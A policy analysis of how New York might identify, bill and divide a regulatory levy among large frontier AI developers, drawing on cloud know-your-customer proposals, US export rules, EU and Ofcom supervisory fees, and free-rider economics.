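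A customer can prevent any single provider from seeing the total computation by training a model in stages with different providers. It might use 6 × 10^25 operations with one provider for the main training run, copy the weights to a second for 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, and finish with 2 × 10^25 on its own machines. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither provider has seen more than 6 × 10^25. This costs little extra because the stages run one after another. Splitting a single stage between distant data centres is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning may also be hard for a provider to recognise, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, as it would when serving customers.

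Affiliates can also divide a training run by opening accounts under different names, and a reseller can hide the final customer from the company that owns the chips. New York adds up affiliates' revenue but has no equally explicit rule for adding up their computation. The phrase "group of persons acting in concert" gives the state a good argument for combining the accounts, but someone would first have to notice that the accounts were connected. Reports from several providers would help if they went to one office, covered usage well below 10^26 operations and named each customer's ultimate owner.

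### The proposal for customer checks

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed checks for AI computing similar to the "know-your-customer" rules that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. The US government would set a computing threshold high enough to exempt most customers and update it as technology changed. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that this could be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

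Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They suggested that providers could secure models and equipment, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against those that break them. They argued that a provider can often tell whether a customer is training a model, and how much computation it has used, from non-confidential information that the provider mostly already has. Their analysis concerns technical feasibility and does not show how reliably providers would identify customers that were trying to hide, which matters most for finding non-registrants.

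### Reporting rules in 2026

In its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The proposal also had sections on foreign resellers and on reporting the training of large AI models. The reporting duty concerned foreign customers whose models could help with malicious cyber activity, so it would not have produced a list of every frontier developer. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that duty in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, and the proposal does not appear to have taken effect.

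California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model and ask whether the customer planned to train one. SB 53 left this requirement out, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

The strongest federal rule in force comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. It took effect on 19 November, and according to BIS (2026), its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. It is wider than a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, which made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for some chip exports to China and Macau.

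According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS adds up computing across "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. A data centre that was already providing significant computing to such companies has 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

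The rule puts pressure on operators to know their customers. If a foreign data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators may also have to identify their customers' customers, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

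The rule would do little to identify the firms that owe New York's levy. It does not apply to computing for a laboratory in Texas or Paris, however large the training run. Its threshold is also very low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses for chips. That is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100s, which would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at the working speed used earlier.

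The rule may not survive unchanged either. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it, which leaves the rule open to challenge. A state that wants reports from cloud providers would do better to put the duty in a statute than to rely on a broad reading of an old definition.

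At the end of November 2026, no American law appeared to require cloud providers to report all very large training runs. The EU's AI Act places its duties on the firm that provides the model rather than the company that rents out the computers.

### Making the platform collect or guarantee the charge

Several governments make online marketplaces liable for charges that overseas sellers might not pay. Since July 2021, the EU has treated a marketplace as the seller when a consumer uses it to buy goods worth up to €150 from outside the EU. The marketplace adds value-added tax (VAT) to the price and pays it to a tax authority. The European Commission reported that governments collected about €2 billion of VAT on low-value imports through the new system in its first six months. Eight businesses accounted for about 91 per cent of the import transactions declared through it. Marketplace liability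 explains only part of the revenue, because the EU abolished a tax exemption for the cheapest imports on the day the marketplace rule took effect.

The United Kingdom made a similar change in January 2021. In 2024 the National Audit Office cited an official estimate that the change was raising about £1.5 billion a year, well above the original forecast. For goods already in the country, the marketplace is liable for VAT only if the seller is based abroad, so some overseas sellers posed as British businesses.

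Electrical waste is a closer comparison because producers in the UK share the cost of collecting and treating it. Overseas sellers on online marketplaces often paid nothing, which left more for registered producers to pay. Since August 2025, marketplaces have had to register, report the weight of equipment that overseas sellers supply through them to UK households, and pay for its treatment. It is too early to measure the effect.

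New York has required marketplaces to collect sales tax on other firms' goods since June 2019, so having platforms collect an AI levy would not be a new idea for the state. But a marketplace can calculate sales tax when the customer pays, while a developer's pro rata share of the levy depends on the regulator's costs and on the other payers. The platform would therefore have to collect at a provisional rate and correct it later. Marketplace collection also spared the state from pursuing many thousands of sellers, whereas New York probably has only five to twelve firms to bill for the AI levy.

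The amounts hardly justify having the platform collect the fee, and it would be cheaper for the office to bill the developer directly. At 0.0104 per cent of revenue, the rate used earlier to raise $10.4 million, the platform would collect about one cent from a $100 sale. A developer with $1 billion of platform sales would owe $104,000 on them.

A guarantee would be more useful. The platform would act only if a developer failed to pay and the office sent it a notice. It would then withhold the debt from the developer's earnings. If a foreign developer owed $1.3 million and a platform paid it $80 million a year, about six days of payments would cover the debt. Britain used a version of this before 2021. From 2016, its tax authority could notify a marketplace that an overseas seller was not complying, and the marketplace became liable for the seller's future VAT if it did not act in time.

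A guarantee would not work when a platform sells a developer's open-weight model and owes the developer nothing. The office would also need to identify the developer before sending a notice, although it could use cloud records to help. And the legislature would have to amend the RAISE Act, which lets the department charge large frontier developers but not their resellers.

### Cost, privacy and policing rivals

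Cloud companies object to the cost and risk of checking what customers tell them. The industry group i2Coalition argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. That would keep costs down, but a developer trying to avoid the levy could sign a false certification. A reasonable compromise would let providers rely on certifications unless the providers' own records contradicted them. A customer that claimed to be training small models while renting 50,000 connected chips for two months would then have to explain the discrepancy.

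The cost of a duty to check customers depends heavily on its threshold. Renting 760 chips for a year at $2 an hour costs about $13 million, which many ordinary businesses might spend. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a provider would have few customers to check even if the duty began at a quarter of that size.

The privacy objection is strongest when a provider must inspect a customer's work. A hospital or a newspaper may rent computers because the provider has promised not to look at its data. But reports on very large runs need only include the customer's name and ultimate owner, the chips used, the dates and the estimated computation. This information is still commercially sensitive, because a competitor could use it to work out when a new model was coming, so the office would have to protect it much as it protects confidential risk summaries.

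Large cloud providers also compete with the developers they would be checking. They already know much about their customers' spending, and a legal duty to investigate could give them a reason to ask for more information. A guarantee could lead a platform to drop a small developer at the first sign of trouble, or to delay paying a rival and blame the regulator. The legislature could reduce these risks by letting a platform withhold money only after an official notice, limiting the amount to the unpaid bill, and barring the platform's model-development staff from seeing the reports. Providers would also have to report their own laboratories' training runs on the same terms.

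## Dividing the bill among the firms that must pay

A regulator that knows its costs and its payers still has to decide how much each firm owes. In symbols, a pro rata levy charges firm i

C × b(i) ÷ B

where C is the cost to recover, b(i) is the firm's own charging base and B is the sum of the charging bases of all the payers. For a given C, a firm's bill depends only on how it compares with the other payers.

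### Five firms and a $20 million bill

Suppose five developers have to split a $20 million bill. P and Q are profitable groups that earn most of their money outside AI. R, S and T sell only AI and lose money, and T is much smaller than the others.

| Firm | Group revenue | Profit | AI revenue | Training computation (FLOP) | Hours of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $400bn | $100bn | $30bn | 4 × 10^27 | 8,000 |
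| Q | $200bn | $60bn | $9bn | 1 × 10^27 | 8,000 |
| R | $60bn | Loss | $60bn | 3 × 10^27 | 12,000 |
| S | $50bn | Loss | $50bn | 1.5 × 10^27 | 10,000 |
| T | $1bn | Loss | $1bn | 0.5 × 10^27 | 2,000 |

Their bills, in millions of dollars, vary widely with the charging base.

| Charging base | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Group revenue | 11.25 | 5.63 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
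| AI revenue | 4.00 | 1.20 | 8.00 | 6.67 | 0.13 |
| Profit | 12.50 | 7.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training computation | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Hours of supervision | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Equal shares are the easiest to administer. The office only has to count the firms, and a firm can lower its bill only by leaving the group or merging with another payer. But T would pay 0.4 per cent of its revenue and P only 0.001 per cent. Every bill also changes with the number of payers, so a sixth firm would cut each share to $3.33 million.

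Group revenue is nearly as easy to check, and New York's office already needs the figure to decide which developers are large. It is hard to manipulate, and for a mature company it changes slowly. But it has little to do with AI. If P bought a supermarket chain with $100 billion in sales, its bill would rise by about $1.1 million, even though the regulator would have no more work.

Charging by AI revenue would shift most of the cost to R and S, which earn the most from the supervised products. It would also start arguments about what counts as AI revenue. A company that adds a chatbot to its search engine may earn more from advertising, and someone would have to estimate how much of the increase came from the model. P could reduce its reported AI revenue by including the model in an office software subscription at no extra charge.

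Profit is a reasonable measure of who can afford to pay, but it works badly in an industry with heavy losses. P and Q would pay everything, although R takes up more of the regulator's time than either of them. The shares would also be unstable. If R made a profit of $40 billion the following year, its bill would rise from nothing to $4 million and P's would fall to $10 million. If all five firms lost money, B would be zero and the formula would be undefined.

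Training computation is the basis closest to the legal definition of a frontier model. At these figures, each 10^26 operations would add roughly $200,000 to a developer's bill, against about $140 million for the computing itself, so the levy would hardly discourage training. But it would revive the disputes about how to count operations, even for developers far above 10^26, because every operation would affect the bill. A firm's bill could also rise or fall sharply from year to year, depending on when it trained its largest model.

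Charging by hours of supervision follows the regulator's costs most closely, and officials can check the hours from their own timesheets. The US nuclear regulator charges for inspections this way. An AI developer would find its bill hard to predict, because one serious incident could double it. Hourly charges usefully encourage developers to answer questions promptly, but also give them a reason to report less.

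The amounts are small for most of these firms. Even $11.25 million is less than 0.003 per cent of P's revenue. For a levy of this size, making each firm's bill easy to check should matter more than matching it precisely to the firm's AI business, because the lawyers and accountants could easily cost more than the amount in dispute.

### The EU's supervisory fee

The EU's Digital Services Act divides the cost of supervision among services according to their number of users, then caps each bill based on profit. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission charges a separate fee for each designated service, as the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) explains.

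The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the procedure. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year, lists the designated services and calculates a basic amount for each. In outline, the formula is:

basic amount = estimated costs × (service's average monthly users in the EU ÷ total for all designated services)

The Commission then adds up the amounts for all of a provider's services and caps the total at 0.05 per cent of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous financial year. If the cap reduces one provider's bill, the Commission spreads the difference over providers still below their own caps.

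A provider that made a loss has a cap of zero and pays nothing. Amazon had revenue of $514 billion in 2022 but a net loss of $2.7 billion, so it owed no fee in the first round.

The cap can greatly change what each firm pays. Suppose P's designated services had 300 million users, Q's 100 million, R's 250 million, S's 100 million and T's 50 million. By users alone, P would owe $7.5 million, Q $2.5 million, and the other three $10 million between them. But R, S and T made losses, so they would pay nothing despite having half the users. Their $10 million would move to P and Q, whose caps are $50 million and $30 million, bringing P's bill to $15 million and Q's to $5 million.

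Meta and TikTok each challenged their bills for 2023 in court. They argued that the method put an unfair burden on profitable firms while loss-making ones paid nothing, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee* reports that TikTok also objected to the Commission's use of outside estimates of monthly users, which it considered flawed. At a hearing in June 2025, according to Reuters, TikTok's lawyer said the Commission had counted people twice if they switched between a phone and a laptop, and both companies objected to a cap based on the whole group's income rather than the subsidiary's. The Commission replied that the provider could draw on the whole group's resources.

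Meta put its fee for 2024 at €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is very close to 0.05 per cent of the $23.2 billion the group earned in 2022, so the cap probably determined Meta's bill. A cap based on the Irish subsidiary's income could have been much lower.

The General Court ruled for both companies on 10 September 2025, but on a narrower ground. The Commission had put its method for counting users in annexes to the individual fee decisions. Those decisions were implementing acts, which apply a law's rules. The court held that the method was an essential part of setting the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, which adds general rules to a law and which the European Parliament or the member states can block (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, press release, 2025).

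The judges found no error in the obligation to pay. They kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could correct the procedure and issue new decisions. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court accepted that the Commission may use a common counting method for all services. Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that it remains unsettled whether the outside data are accurate enough.

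The Commission does not appear to have replaced the method since. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated 31 March, both judgments were under appeal, so they were not final and the 12 months had not started to run. The Commission kept charging under the 2023 regulation and collected €54.8 million at the end of 2025 to cover its costs for 2026. Every provider paid on time, but the report lists eleven pending cases over three years of fees, brought by Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and the adult website Stripchat.

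New York could easily avoid the Commission's mistake by setting its charging base in a rule. The state's administrative procedure law treats a general statement that prescribes a fee as a rule, and an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. If the department announced its charging base only in a letter accompanying the first bills, a developer could challenge the bills without having to show that the base was unfair. The rule should also explain how the department will measure the base, because the Commission lost over measurement.

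### Ofcom's online-safety fees

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, sent its first online-safety invoices in October 2026. They recover the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers social networks, search engines, pornography sites and other services. Ofcom was not allowed to charge until it had a statement of its charging principles in force, as its *Statement of Charging Principles* explains.

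Ofcom bases its fees on qualifying worldwide revenue, which is roughly what a provider earns in all countries from the regulated parts of its services. According to its guide for providers, *Online safety fees* (2025, updated October 2026), Ofcom divides its costs by the total qualifying revenue of all the payers to get a single percentage, then charges each provider that percentage of its own qualifying revenue. This is the general formula with the steps in a different order.

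A provider must pay if its qualifying revenue is at least £250 million, unless it earns less than £10 million from UK users. Ofcom recommended the £250 million threshold, and the technology secretary accepted it in a November 2025 letter (Kendall, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, 2025). More than 40 providers notified Ofcom for the first year.

Before the final percentage was available, Ofcom told providers to expect 0.02 to 0.03 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At those rates, a provider just above the threshold would pay £50,000 to £75,000. If eight AI developers split the bill equally, the fee would jump much more at New York's threshold, from nothing to $1.3 million.

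Ofcom's rules also suggest how a regulator might measure AI revenue. A provider must split income that comes partly from a regulated service "on a just and reasonable basis". It should normally include at least some of any income it would not have earned without that service, even if another part of the business received the money. By the same test, a software company would count part of its income from office subscriptions as AI revenue if customers paid more because the package included a model.

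Providers do most of the work. Ofcom expects a spreadsheet showing the calculation, a written explanation of the assumptions and a reconciliation with the accounts, and a senior manager has to vouch for the evidence. Some of the first submissions still left out information, which Ofcom had to demand formally. Ofcom also tells providers to count revenue gross or net as they do in their ordinary accounts. This is simple, but in AI it would preserve the accounting differences between developers that sell directly and those that sell through a cloud platform.

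Meta has challenged Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to calculate both fees and maximum fines, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*. The High Court in London heard the case in October 2026. Meta's lawyer said Ofcom's approach could leave companies like Meta paying "the vast majority of Ofcom's costs", even though the law covers many other services. Meta wants a calculation based on the UK. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th September 2025* (2025), a record of proceedings in Parliament, gives Ofcom's main reasons for using worldwide revenue, which are that online services are global and that the Act applies to any service with links to the UK, wherever the company is based. The case was still awaiting judgment in early November, according to Rebel News' *Ofcom need not name a 'specific task' to demand platform data*.

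Meta's argument matters much less for fees than for fines. If two payers had worldwide revenues of £100 billion and £10 billion, and each earned 5 per cent of that in the UK, the larger firm would pay 91 per cent of the bill whether fees were based on worldwide or UK revenue. Switching to UK revenue would lower its share only if it earned a smaller percentage of its revenue there than the other firm did. If it earned 4 per cent there and the smaller firm 8 per cent, its share would drop to 83 per cent. The maximum fine is a percentage of one company's revenue and doesn't depend on anyone else's, so the choice of base affects it directly.

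The same reasoning applies to New York. A levy based on sales in the state would change the bills only to the extent that some developers made a larger share of their sales there than others did.

### What New York's existing levies suggest

The Department of Financial Services could adapt its levy on virtual-currency firms, with its regulatory component and its supervisory component based on size classes.

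Suppose the department recovered half of the $20 million by charging each firm an equal regulatory component of $2 million. It could divide the other half by size, counting P and Q as large, R and S as medium, and T as small, with weights of four, two and one. P and Q would then pay $5.08 million each, R and S $3.54 million each, and T $2.77 million. T would pay much less than an equal share, but nearly a hundred times what it would pay if the bill were divided by group revenue. The result depends heavily on the weights and on the share of the cost split equally, both of which are invented here.

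The virtual-currency levy is more useful as a guide to administering a fee than to interpreting "pro rata". New York's Financial Services Law lets the superintendent divide the cost of supervising virtual-currency firms in whatever proportions he or she considers just and reasonable. For domestic insurers, the same law requires the department to divide costs pro rata, in proportion to the premiums each insurer receives in New York. The RAISE Act also uses the term "pro rata", but without the charging base that accompanies it in the insurance rule.

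A developer could argue from this that "pro rata" requires shares proportional to a measurable quantity, which would rule out broad size classes and perhaps equal shares. The department could reply that the legislature deliberately left the base open, and that equal shares are also proportional, with each firm counted as one. Courts often accept an agency's reasonable choice when a statute leaves a technical detail open, so equal shares would probably survive a challenge, but size classes would be riskier.

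Group revenue looks like the safest choice for the department because it is easy to check and the resulting charges are clearly proportional. P would object to paying more than half the bill, but the department could partly answer that objection with a cap.

### The reference year

Ofcom's 2026–27 fees depend on revenue in calendar year 2024, and its next round will use 2025. *Paying the price of online safety*, by the law firm Katten, notes that the gap is normally two years. The gap gives companies time to finish their accounts and Ofcom time to check them before it sets the percentage.

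A two-year delay favours fast-growing firms. If S had revenue of $10 billion two years ago and the others had not grown, it would pay about $300,000 instead of $1.41 million, and the other firms would make up the difference. It would be more accurate for AI developers to use revenue from the previous calendar year, as the RAISE Act does to decide who must pay. However, some firms would not have audited figures when the department's fiscal year began on 1 April. The department could send provisional bills in the spring and correct them later, much as it does for virtual-currency firms.

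Reporting revenue by calendar year also means some work for companies whose financial years don't end in December. Microsoft's ends in June, so it would have to combine parts of two financial years. The department could divide the bill using revenue from each company's last complete financial year, but it would still need calendar-year revenue to apply the Act's $500 million test.

### Caps, floors and new entrants

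A cap on each firm's share protects large groups from paying for most of the regulator. Suppose no firm could pay more than $8 million, 40 per cent of the total. Under a group-revenue base, P would save $3.25 million, which the other four would have to cover unless the state did. If the firms covered it, Q's bill would rise from $5.63 million to $7.72 million and T's from about $28,000 to $39,000.

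A cap based on revenue would protect small firms without exempting every company that made a loss. If no developer paid more than 0.1 per cent of its revenue, T's bill could never exceed $1 million, even under an equal split. R's cap would be $60 million, far more than it was likely to owe. The EU's cap depends on profit instead, so it can exempt a huge company after one bad year.

A smaller problem is that issuing T's $28,000 bill, checking the firm's figures and answering its questions could cost the regulator more than the bill brings in. A minimum charge of $100,000 would cover that work and would still be only 0.01 per cent of T's revenue.

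The simplest way to charge a developer that joins partway through a year is by the day. A developer joining on 1 October would owe about half a year's share in a fiscal year ending on 31 March. The regulator would then either reduce the other firms' bills or carry the extra money forward. The Commission's system is less flexible because it collects each year's money in advance. The Commission designated WhatsApp on 26 January 2026, after providers had already paid for that year's supervision. Stripchat lost its designation in 2025 but is still contesting a fee that the Commission set that year.

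Start-up costs can also fall unfairly on the first payers. If New York bought a $5 million computer system in its first year and charged developers for it immediately, a developer that joined in year two would use a system its competitors had paid for. Charging $1 million a year for five years would share the cost with later entrants.

### Correcting the total

A regulator that bills in advance will almost never spend exactly what it collects. The European Commission expected its supervision under the Digital Services Act to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. The surplus of €15.7 million was more than a quarter of the estimate. The Commission will subtract the surplus from its estimated costs for 2027, so providers wait two years for the benefit.

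Ofcom corrects its total sooner. Under the Online Safety Act's *Part 6 Duties of providers of regulated services*, it must publish its costs and the fees it received after each charging year, and carry any surplus or deficit into the next one. Its much smaller levy on video-on-demand services works similarly. According to Ofcom's *ODPS fees statement 2026 2027*, the total for 2026–27 was £158,616, after an adjustment of £10,254 for earlier years. Ofcom postponed recovering some of the costs until 2027–28 because an expected payer had stopped providing a service.

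Carrying a surplus forward works well if the same firms pay in similar proportions every year. Otherwise, some firms get back more than they overpaid and others get back less. Suppose the regulator spent only $15 million of the $20 million, so that P had overpaid by $2.8 million on the group-revenue base. If the regulator subtracted the $5 million surplus from the next year's total and divided that year's bill equally, P would get back only $1 million. Crediting each firm with its own overpayment avoids this, and would take little extra work with five to twelve payers.

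### Appeals against a bill

Changing one firm's charging base changes the other firms' shares. If P persuaded a court that $100 billion of its revenue should not count, its bill would fall by $1.43 million and the other four would together owe that much more, possibly after they had closed their accounts for the year. The regulator could set a short deadline for objections before it issues final bills and add the cost of later corrections to the following year's bills. In New York, a firm usually has four months to start an Article 78 proceeding challenging a state agency's decision, and that deadline would limit the uncertainty.

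Firms that appeal a fee should normally pay it first and claim a refund if they win. The EU's providers have done this through three rounds of litigation, and the Commission has had the money it needed. If firms could withhold payment during an appeal, a single large payer could leave a small office without most of its income.

A firm also needs enough information to check its bill, including the total cost and the sum of the charging bases. With so few payers, that sum can reveal commercial secrets. If P and Q were listed companies with public revenue, and R, S and T were private, R could subtract its own revenue and the public figures from the sum and learn that S and T had combined revenue of $51 billion. The department could publish the percentage rounded to two significant figures, have an independent accountant confirm the exact sum, and let a court see the details in confidence.

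### Several regulators charging for the same work

A developer may soon have to pay fees to more than one government. New York is the only state with a levy of this kind, but other states could copy it, and both federal proposals include fees. If five states each ran a $10 million office and charged the same eight developers equally, each developer would pay $6.25 million a year, partly for five sets of officials to read the same incident reports.

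Each state could collect only what its own office cost, so the levies would not tax the same revenue five times over in the usual sense, even if every state used worldwide revenue as its charging base. The waste would come from duplicated work, which the states could remedy by having it done once.

New York's law already allows for some of this. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that follows the federal rule then meets the state's reporting duty, although it must send New York a copy of each report. The Act does not reduce the developer's share of the levy in return. Its bill would fall only if the office saved money by relying on the federal review.

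Crediting developers for fees they pay elsewhere leaves a gap in the regulator's budget, even if it sounds fairer. Suppose New York spent $3 million of its $20 million budget on reviewing incidents, and a federal office did the same work. If New York stopped its own reviews, its budget would fall to $17 million and every developer's fee would fall by 15 per cent. If New York continued them and gave R a $500,000 credit for its federal fee, the other developers or the taxpayer would have to make up that amount. If every developer claimed a credit, no developer would be left to cover the gap.

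Governments can also have one supervisor do the work and collect the fee. The EU has moved some powers over financial benchmarks from national authorities to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). ESMA now invoices benchmark administrators based outside the EU, as Agence Europe's *ESMA’s invoicing rules for administrators of third-country benchmarks published in Official Journal* (2026) reports. American states could likewise agree that one state will review a developer's safety framework and the others will pay part of the cost. New York would need to decide whether paying another state counted as an expense of "administering the obligations" in its own Act. If it did, the department could include the payment in the levy, and developers would pay for one review instead of several.

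## Who benefits without paying, and how strong the incentive is

A pro rata levy works as intended only if every firm that owes it pays. A firm that doesn't pay leaves its share to the others or to taxpayers, and still benefits from the regulator's work. Firms that don't owe it, and governments, can also legally benefit without paying.

### Three kinds of free rider

A company that hasn't registered may be hiding, or it may not know that the law applies to it. According to the National Audit Office's *The packaging recycling obligations* (2018), the British supermarket group Costcutter didn't know the full extent of its obligations. UK rules make companies that handle a lot of packaging pay towards recycling it. A Costcutter subsidiary had registered, but managers didn't realise that other companies in the group also had to, or that a 2005 change had made the group responsible for its franchised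 stores. The regulator didn't notice from 1997 to 2014, while the group avoided contributions on almost 40,000 tonnes of packaging. A large company that trained one frontier model through a little-known subsidiary could make the same mistake.

A lawful outsider is a firm that the legislature has not required to pay. A developer with $50 million in revenue can use the evaluation methods a regulator publishes, and its customers may trust AI products more because someone supervises the market leaders. Hosts and software companies benefit in the same way. Most of this adds nothing to the regulator's spending, since a published test costs the same however many firms read it. There is a case for charging outsiders only when they create work for the regulator, as smaller developers do when they report incidents.

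A government can also free ride on another country's regulator. If British officials find a flaw in an American model and the developer fixes it before a worldwide release, people in Portugal are safer at no cost to Portuguese taxpayers.

### Why voluntary payment falls short

The economist Mancur Olson explained the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When all members of a group enjoy a benefit whether or not they have paid for it, each member bears the full cost of its own contribution but receives only part of what that contribution provides. The group therefore buys too little of the benefit, even if every member wants more.

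Suppose each dollar spent on a regulator brings five developers a total of $3 in benefits, perhaps because an accident at one would frighten customers of all five. If they benefit equally, a developer that contributes a dollar gets back 60 cents. Each does better by keeping its money, and if all five do so, the regulator gets nothing.

A small group can avoid this outcome if one member has enough at stake. A developer that receives half the benefit gets $1.50 for each dollar it spends, so it gains by paying even if nobody else does. Olson called such a group "privileged" and noted that its small members tend to exploit the large one. The large member will still spend too little. Extra spending brings smaller benefits as the regulator grows, and the large developer stops once a dollar brings the group only $1.90, because its own share is then 95 cents.

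Frontier AI might be a privileged group. P, the largest of the five example firms, has revenue of $400 billion. If an accident at another developer would cost P $10 billion in profit, and a regulator reduced the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.3 percentage points, the regulator would be worth $30 million a year to P, more than the whole $20 million bill. But a regulator would also restrain P, and Olson's argument applies only to groups that want what they are asked to fund. A developer that expects supervision to cost it more than it gains has no reason to contribute, and one that pays voluntarily will probably want a say in how the regulator works.

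Olson saw two main ways to get people to pay. A government can compel them, as it does with taxes and levies, or the group can offer something extra that only contributors receive, which he called a selective incentive.

### What one exit costs the firms that stay

If m firms share a fixed cost C equally, each pays C/m. When one leaves, each of the others pays C/(m − 1), an increase of

C / (m(m − 1))

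For $20 million and five firms, the bill rises by $1 million, from $4 million to $5 million.

When the regulator divides the bill by revenue, a firm's departure raises the remaining firms' bills by an amount that depends on the departing firm's revenue. Each remaining bill is multiplied by B/(B − b), where B is the payers' total revenue before the departure and b is the revenue of the firm that left. The table gives the bills in millions of dollars.

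| Firm | All five pay | P leaves | T leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11.25 | – | 11.27 |
| Q | 5.63 | 12.86 | 5.63 |
| R | 1.69 | 3.86 | 1.69 |
| S | 1.41 | 3.22 | 1.41 |
| T | 0.03 | 0.06 | – |

Losing P multiplies the other bills by about 2.3. Losing T costs P about $16,000 and the others less.

These figures assume that the regulator spends the same amount after a firm leaves. If P withdrew from the market, the regulator would save the fifth of its hours that it had spent on P. Its costs might fall to $16 million, and Q would pay $10.3 million. A firm that operates without registering saves the regulator nothing, because it still needs supervision and the regulator also has to look for it.

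With so few payers, each has a good reason to notice when a rival doesn't pay. In 2017, 7,002 companies registered in the UK's packaging scheme and paid £73 million towards recycling. If they had split a fixed bill of that size equally, one company leaving would have cost each of the others about £1.50. If one of five AI developers left a scheme whose fixed bill was split the same way, each of the others would pay $1 million more.

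### When one exit leads to another

A higher bill can drive out more payers, because a firm has a financial reason to leave once its bill exceeds what it would lose in sales and expected penalties by leaving. Suppose five firms split a $20 million bill equally and one closes. Leaving would cost the other four $4.5 million, $6 million, $8 million and $25 million. Each firm's share rises from $4 million to $5 million, so the first of the four leaves. The share then rises to $6.67 million and the second leaves, then to $10 million and the third leaves. The last firm pays the full $20 million, because leaving would cost it $25 million.

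No firm's bill can exceed the regulator's total cost of $20 million, so a firm that would lose more than that by leaving will always stay. R has revenue of $60 billion. If New York accounts for just 1 per cent of that, leaving the state would cost R $600 million in sales. For T, 1 per cent of revenue is $10 million. If T keeps 30 cents of each dollar, leaving would cost it $3 million, which is less than its $4 million equal share of the bill. T might leave, but the other firms would not follow it over an extra $1 million each. If the regulator split the bill in proportion to revenue, T would owe only about $28,000 and would have no reason to leave.

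A firm that stays in the state but hides from the regulator keeps its sales, so it risks only the penalties. Other firms could do the same if they saw a rival get away with it.

Swiss charges for recycling electronics show how exits can spread. *Extended Producer Responsibility (EPR) and the Impact of Online Sales*, an OECD working paper by Hilton, Sherrington and colleagues (2019), describes a voluntary scheme in which shops add a disposal fee to the price. Many customers avoided the fee by buying from abroad. The scheme's income fell but the amount of waste did not, and raising the fee would have pushed more customers abroad. Compulsory membership might have closed about 60 per cent of the gap, but the rest came from free riding that it would not have stopped.

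An AI levy is unlikely to have this effect on customers. If R passed on its whole $1.69 million share, the price of a $100 purchase would rise by less than a third of a cent.

### Whether the levy is worth evading

R's share is about 0.003 per cent of its revenue, or what it earns in 15 minutes. A large developer is unlikely to risk a public dispute with the state to save so little. If the shares were equal, T would be more tempted not to pay, because it is so much smaller.

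The duties and disclosures that come with registration are a stronger reason to avoid it. A private developer has to name its significant owners. Section 1428 expressly keeps only contact details out of the published list of filers, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), so an investor who wants to stay anonymous could reasonably worry that the office might publish its name. A developer that registers also acknowledges that it is a large frontier developer, so it would struggle to deny this if the Attorney General later sued it for publishing no safety framework.

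But registration doesn't create most of those duties. A developer above the thresholds has to publish a framework and report incidents whether or not it registers, so not registering only makes it harder for the state to notice it. A developer that already publishes a framework to comply with California's law also gains little by not registering. The incentive is strongest for a firm that doesn't comply with the rules anywhere.

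Few estimates exist of what compliance costs a frontier developer, and none appears to isolate New York's requirements. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system costing €170,000, plus the cost of verification. That estimate was for systems such as recruitment software, so it is of little use in judging costs at a laboratory that spends billions. Staff costs give a rough idea. If R needed ten specialists at $500,000 each to write its framework, assess risks and deal with regulators, it would spend $5 million a year, about three times its levy.

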